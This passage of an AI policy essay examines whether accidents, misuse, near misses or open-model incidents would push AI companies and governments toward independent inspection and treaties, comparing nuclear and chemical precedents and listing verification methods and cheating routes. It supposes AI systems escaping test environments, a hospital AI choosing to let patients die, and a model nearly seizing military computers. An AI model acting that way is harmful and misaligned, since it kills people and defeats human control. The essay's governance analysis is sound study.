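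Birkland's *After Disaster* applied this idea to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His later article, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Interest groups often then tried to widen or contain the debate.

Attention does not always lead to reform. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also get enormous attention but seldom change policy. DeLeo and colleagues attribute this to conflict, because each side heavily promotes its own account of the problem and the solution. They also report that a single event rarely creates an opening for reform, that several similar events are more likely to, and that the opening closes when the public and the media lose interest. Even a new law may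 only give existing agencies more money.

AI policy resembles both examples. As with oil spills, Congress already has draft bills, and most Americans favor independent testing. But people disagree about whether the main danger is AI escaping control, criminals misusing it, or China gaining a lead, and each camp could treat the same accident as proof that it was right.

International agreements are even harder to reach. The Option Space's *When have warning shots led to international...*, a comparison of past crises, suggests that they depend on five conditions: a capable international body, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments with compatible interests, and a ready solution. About 140,000 people left their homes after Three Mile Island, but the accident did no harm abroad and led to no treaty. Fallout from Chernobyl spread across Europe in 1986, and within five months governments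 had adopted two binding conventions, on early warning and on assistance. They acted that quickly largely because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could draft the conventions and the Soviet Union was already a member.

Fukushima got the same severity rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the scale, but led only to a non-binding plan. Even the conventions adopted after Chernobyl did not provide for reactor inspections. The comparison covers only a few well-known cases, so the five conditions are a rough guide at best.

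### The argument over warning shots

In AI policy, a "warning shot" is an event that does limited or no harm but alerts people to a much larger danger. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call the July break-in "a clear warning shot". Others doubt that such events will teach people the right lesson.

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the book's website, argues that an AI able to take over the world would not make a clumsy attempt and fail, so any disaster that people survive will probably involve a weaker system. Companies could then blame that system's particular faults. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping, the company might even say that a more intelligent model would have seen through the trick.

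*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) lists conditions for an event to lead to effective limits on AI. The event has to be likely to happen, and to happen early enough for people to act on it. It should be shocking, sudden and unexpected. People have to blame AI for it and become hostile to further development, and somebody has to have a policy ready. The post concludes that an event meeting all these conditions may never happen.

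The skeptics often cite COVID-19, which killed millions of people, yet governments did not make cheap preparations for the next pandemic. Soares made an early version of this argument in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022). One reply there is that COVID is a single example, and governments may have done better with ozone-destroying chemicals and the taboo against chemical weapons. The chemical weapons example is only mildly encouraging, since 72 years passed between the Geneva Protocol and the treaty that provided for inspections.

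*Warning shots* (2026), a post from the newsletter The Real AI, argues that politicians will act before a deadly AI accident once they understand that a single incident could kill everyone, including them. With earlier dangers, they could usually wait for a disaster because their own lives were not at stake. The post compares AI to nuclear weapons. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to abolish these weapons, but they could not agree on the details, including inspection. So fear may lead governments to negotiate without persuading them to accept inspectors.

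The events of 2026 fit neither side perfectly. *Will there be warning shots?*, written in 2025, described the response to earlier signs of danger as "a collective shrug". The Hugging Face incident drew a stronger response, and within two months two companies had promised evaluators permanent access. But the pressure came mostly from insiders who already understood the danger. Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that an event only works as a warning for people who already know what it means, and so far that seems right.

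### Deaths traced to one company's model

Elmore imagines an AI that runs life-support machines in many hospitals and decides that costs and suffering would be lowest if the patients died. Several thousand people die. One hospital blames a power outage and another a faulty software update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest, and a powerful industry may try to suppress the finding.

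If investigators did trace the deaths quickly, the developer would get most of the blame, along with the hospitals that trusted its model. Its competitors would probably suffer too. Covino and colleagues point out that the July incident could have happened at any frontier company, and the same would probably be true of a deadlier failure.

Nuclear power shows that blame for one accident can spread to a whole industry. The Washington research institute CNAS (2025) cites an analysis that links the Three Mile Island accident to a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide. Some of that fall probably had other causes, such as high interest rates. AI companies may also lose less than the nuclear industry did, because people have kept using chatbots that they say they don't trust.

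Inspection is more likely after this kind of accident than after the others. Hospitals could refuse to buy from any developer without an independent audit, as Ford did with its suppliers, and competitors would want to prove that they were more careful. The company at fault, however, would face thousands of lawsuits, and its lawyers would want to limit what evaluators saw and published, so it would probably begin with denial and allow access only later. Congress might also act, but many people would have stopped paying attention before most of the SAFE AI Act took effect.

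### Deliberate misuse

If a terrorist used AI to make a virus, people would mainly blame the terrorist and might not even learn that AI had helped. Scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from, and a virus designed with AI might look no different from a natural one. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* describes how hard it would be to find evidence in a company's records. The company may not have kept the conversations, the attacker may have spread the work over several accounts and models, and the company may prefer to hide what happened.

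Investigators might more easily detect AI's role in a cyberattack, for example from how fast the attacker wrote code. But the public would have to notice the damage. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States, did no physical damage, but it caused shortages and panic buying, and the White House became involved.

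Companies would share the blame if several models had the same weakness. They would also have a good argument in their favor, that AI is needed to counter the harms it enables. After an AI-assisted spying campaign in 2025, Anthropic argued that the abilities attackers had used also made its model, Claude, crucial for cyber defense. The argument has some merit, since Hugging Face said that restrictions on commercial models had hampered its own response in July. Governments facing a pandemic would likewise have a reason to want more AI for developing medicines.

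The most likely result is therefore more secrecy about dangerous abilities, stricter control of who can use the best models, and more government money for AI defense. Inspectors could still help, for example by testing a company's safeguards and checking that it keeps adequate records. But a misuse disaster gives a company less reason to open its training process to outsiders. Similarly, nobody made drug companies accept weapons inspectors after the anthrax letters of 2001. If the attacker were a hostile state, the government might even take control of the most capable models.

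### A downloadable or foreign model

Anyone can copy and alter a freely downloadable model, and its developer can't see what people do with it or take it back. After an accident, people could blame the developer, whoever altered the model, or whoever ran it, and all three might be in different countries.

Politicians would probably not put much of the blame on American frontier companies, and some of those companies might benefit. They could argue that the accident showed the danger of open models, or the need to stay ahead of China. The public might distinguish less between companies, since many people have no opinion about individual ones, but anger at "AI" would give Anthropic or OpenAI little reason to admit inspectors if neither had anything to do with the accident.

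National inspection wouldn't solve the problem either. American inspectors have no right to enter a Chinese laboratory, and they would be too late once a model had been released. The US government would more likely respond with bans on foreign models, tighter limits on chip exports and closer control of its own companies.

In principle, this kind of accident makes the best case for a treaty, because only an agreement between governments could provide for checks abroad. Chernobyl is an encouraging precedent, since the Soviet government first hid the accident and then joined the new conventions. Nuclear operators also founded an international association with peer reviews like those of American utilities. But AI has no body like the IAEA that both Washington and Beijing already belong to and trust to handle such an accident. If people thought a rival government had caused the harm deliberately,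 they would probably demand retaliation before mutual inspections.

### A near miss without victims

A near miss is the easiest kind of accident to dismiss. The essayist Gwern writes that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". The same incident can look like a narrow escape to one person and a minor, easily fixed bug to another. Each time nothing terrible happens, people can take it as further evidence that the system is safe.

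Sociologists call this the normalization of deviance. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies the idea to Three Mile Island, where staff improvised workarounds for minor faults that became standard practice over the years. AI companies could get used to models escaping their test environments in the same way. *Q&A*, an interview with researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, also suggests that people would lose control of AI gradually at first, so there may be no single event to react to.

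Outsiders would blame the company whose model misbehaved if they found out, but they might never find out. Covino and colleagues think the Hugging Face incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in California, Illinois and New York, even though it involved a break-in at another company. An escape would be even easier to keep quiet if the model never left its developer's own network. Companies will therefore probably keep most near misses secret.

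But a near miss that becomes public can have a large effect. Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths, but it still led utilities to accept peer inspection. The Hugging Face incident led to offers of access, partly because the victim had its own records. Better reporting rules might do more to bring about inspection than a slightly worse accident, because they would let outsiders learn from cases that companies now handle alone.

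A near miss could also alarm the government more than the public. If a model nearly took over military computers, officials might decide that no private company should have it. Government control could improve security, but it would probably shut out evaluators such as METR. Foreign inspectors would then have to seek access to a secret state laboratory.

### What treaty inspectors would need to see

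Embedded evaluators try to find out whether one company understands and manages its risks. Treaty inspectors would have the harder job of convincing a rival government that nobody was cheating.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this job into four questions. The table combines them with methods and tricks from that paper and from *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024).

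| Question | What inspectors could use | How a government might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer train and run its models as it declared? | Logs from the chips, data passing between chips, repeating part of the training | Supply false code or data designed to pass the check |
| Do the models meet the agreed rules? | Safety tests on the declared models | Submit a different model from the one it uses |
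| Do the declared activities account for all the computing at known data centers? | Site visits, power meters, devices that monitor the network | Disguise how much power a site uses |
| Are there hidden data centers? | Satellite images, customs and bank records, whistleblowers | Build underground, buy through shell companies, make its own chips |

Voluntary evaluations have so far dealt mainly with the second question and parts of the first. No program at Anthropic or OpenAI looks for secret data centers. But these programs provide practice for part of a treaty inspection, since Wasil and colleagues want inspectors to interview developers' staff and examine documents, training records and perhaps code. Baker and colleagues think interviews and whistleblower programs could start fairly soon, while methods that rely on chips and sensors still need much research.

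A strict treaty would also need inspectors on site much more often than the chemical one does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and requiring approval and monitoring for those above 10²². To enforce this, it would prohibit keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips.

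The 16-chip limit makes sense. If each chip did 500 trillion useful calculations a second, 16 of them would need about four years to reach the banned level. But they could reach the monitoring threshold in about two weeks, so some smaller violations would still be possible.

By comparison, inspectors on routine visits under the chemical treaty can spend at most about 2 percent of the year at a plant with Schedule 2 chemicals. Scher and colleagues want much more because they aim to stop the development of superintelligence, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where they work, thinks could kill everyone. A treaty that only required safety tests before release could be less intrusive, but inspectors would still need a way to know that they had tested the right model.

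### Why the chemical bargain may not transfer

A ban on chemical weapons threatened almost none of the American chemical companies' business, but AI companies now sell to militaries. The US military's Maven Smart System, which uses AI to find targets, has about 80,000 users, and *Warning shots for AI existential risk* reports that adding language models made targeting five times faster. Even Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over limits on military use, not whether to supply the military.

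A treaty could exempt military work, but then a government could carry out forbidden training at a military site. If the treaty covered military sites, inspectors might learn what the armed forces can do. The US government turned against random chemical inspections in 1991 because of the same worry.

AI secrets are also easier to steal and use. A competitor who learned a secret chemical process from an inspector would still need to build a plant, whereas a thief who stole a model's weights could run the model immediately, given enough chips. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information.

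Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors might not need to see a model's weights. Both sides could examine a small group of computers, lock them up and use them to run the checks, so that inspectors received only the results. Chemical plants can protect a secret process in a similar way. But chemical inspectors could use proven methods, while many of the systems for checking AI don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a determined attacker.

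Even if AI companies were satisfied with these protections, their governments might not be. The United States rejected inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, and it could keep Chinese inspectors out of OpenAI even if OpenAI agreed to admit them. Governments can also end access for unrelated reasons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how Russia stopped American inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in 2022. Russia suspended its participation the next year, citing Western support for Ukraine.

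Governments have accepted very intrusive inspections when they wanted an agreement badly enough. START I, an earlier treaty, let American and Russian inspectors stay at some of each other's sites around the clock and search every vehicle large enough to carry a missile or another item the treaty limited. That is a useful precedent for foreign inspectors at a data center, although inspectors checking what leaves the site would find a memory stick much harder to spot than a missile.

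### Could chips replace the trade penalties?

Governments could plausibly recreate the chemical industry's incentives. Chemical companies stood to lose exports if their country stayed outside the treaty. AI companies need huge numbers of specialized chips, and few companies can make the best ones. Governments that control the supply could allow sales only to buyers who accept inspection.

Some companies would then profit from inspection. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to more than a dozen countries, which stops harmless uses along with military ones. If sellers could verify how buyers used the chips, Washington might replace some of these bans with conditional sales. Chipmakers would earn more, and developers in those countries would get chips they can't legally buy now. Both groups would have reason to lobby for inspection, as chemical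 exporters did in 1997.

The ozone treaty of 1987 shows how quickly an industry can change sides. According to The Option Space, chemical companies successfully resisted limits on ozone-destroying chemicals for ten years. Then DuPont developed profitable substitutes and began to support regulation, and the treaty added trade sanctions against countries that stayed out. A chipmaker with reliable verification built into its products might similarly want a law requiring such verification.

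But this pressure would fall mainly on countries that can't make enough chips themselves. The chemical treaty's penalties threatened American companies because 65 other countries had ratified it without waiting for the United States. No group of countries now seems able to cut American developers off from chips. China could respond to pressure by making more of its own, and Scher and colleagues warn that monitoring will become harder as chip production spreads.

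Chip supply could therefore help persuade smaller AI powers to join a treaty, but the United States and China would need some other reason, possibly fear, to agree first. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the September 11 attacks as shocks that led even rival governments to cooperate fairly quickly. A terrible AI accident might have the same effect, especially if both governments thought it could have happened in their own country.

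After a deadlier accident, AI companies and governments would still need inspection methods that worked. American chemical companies began their trial inspections eight years before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. If AI companies and governments wait for a disaster before they start testing, public attention may fade before they have reliable methods to put in a treaty.
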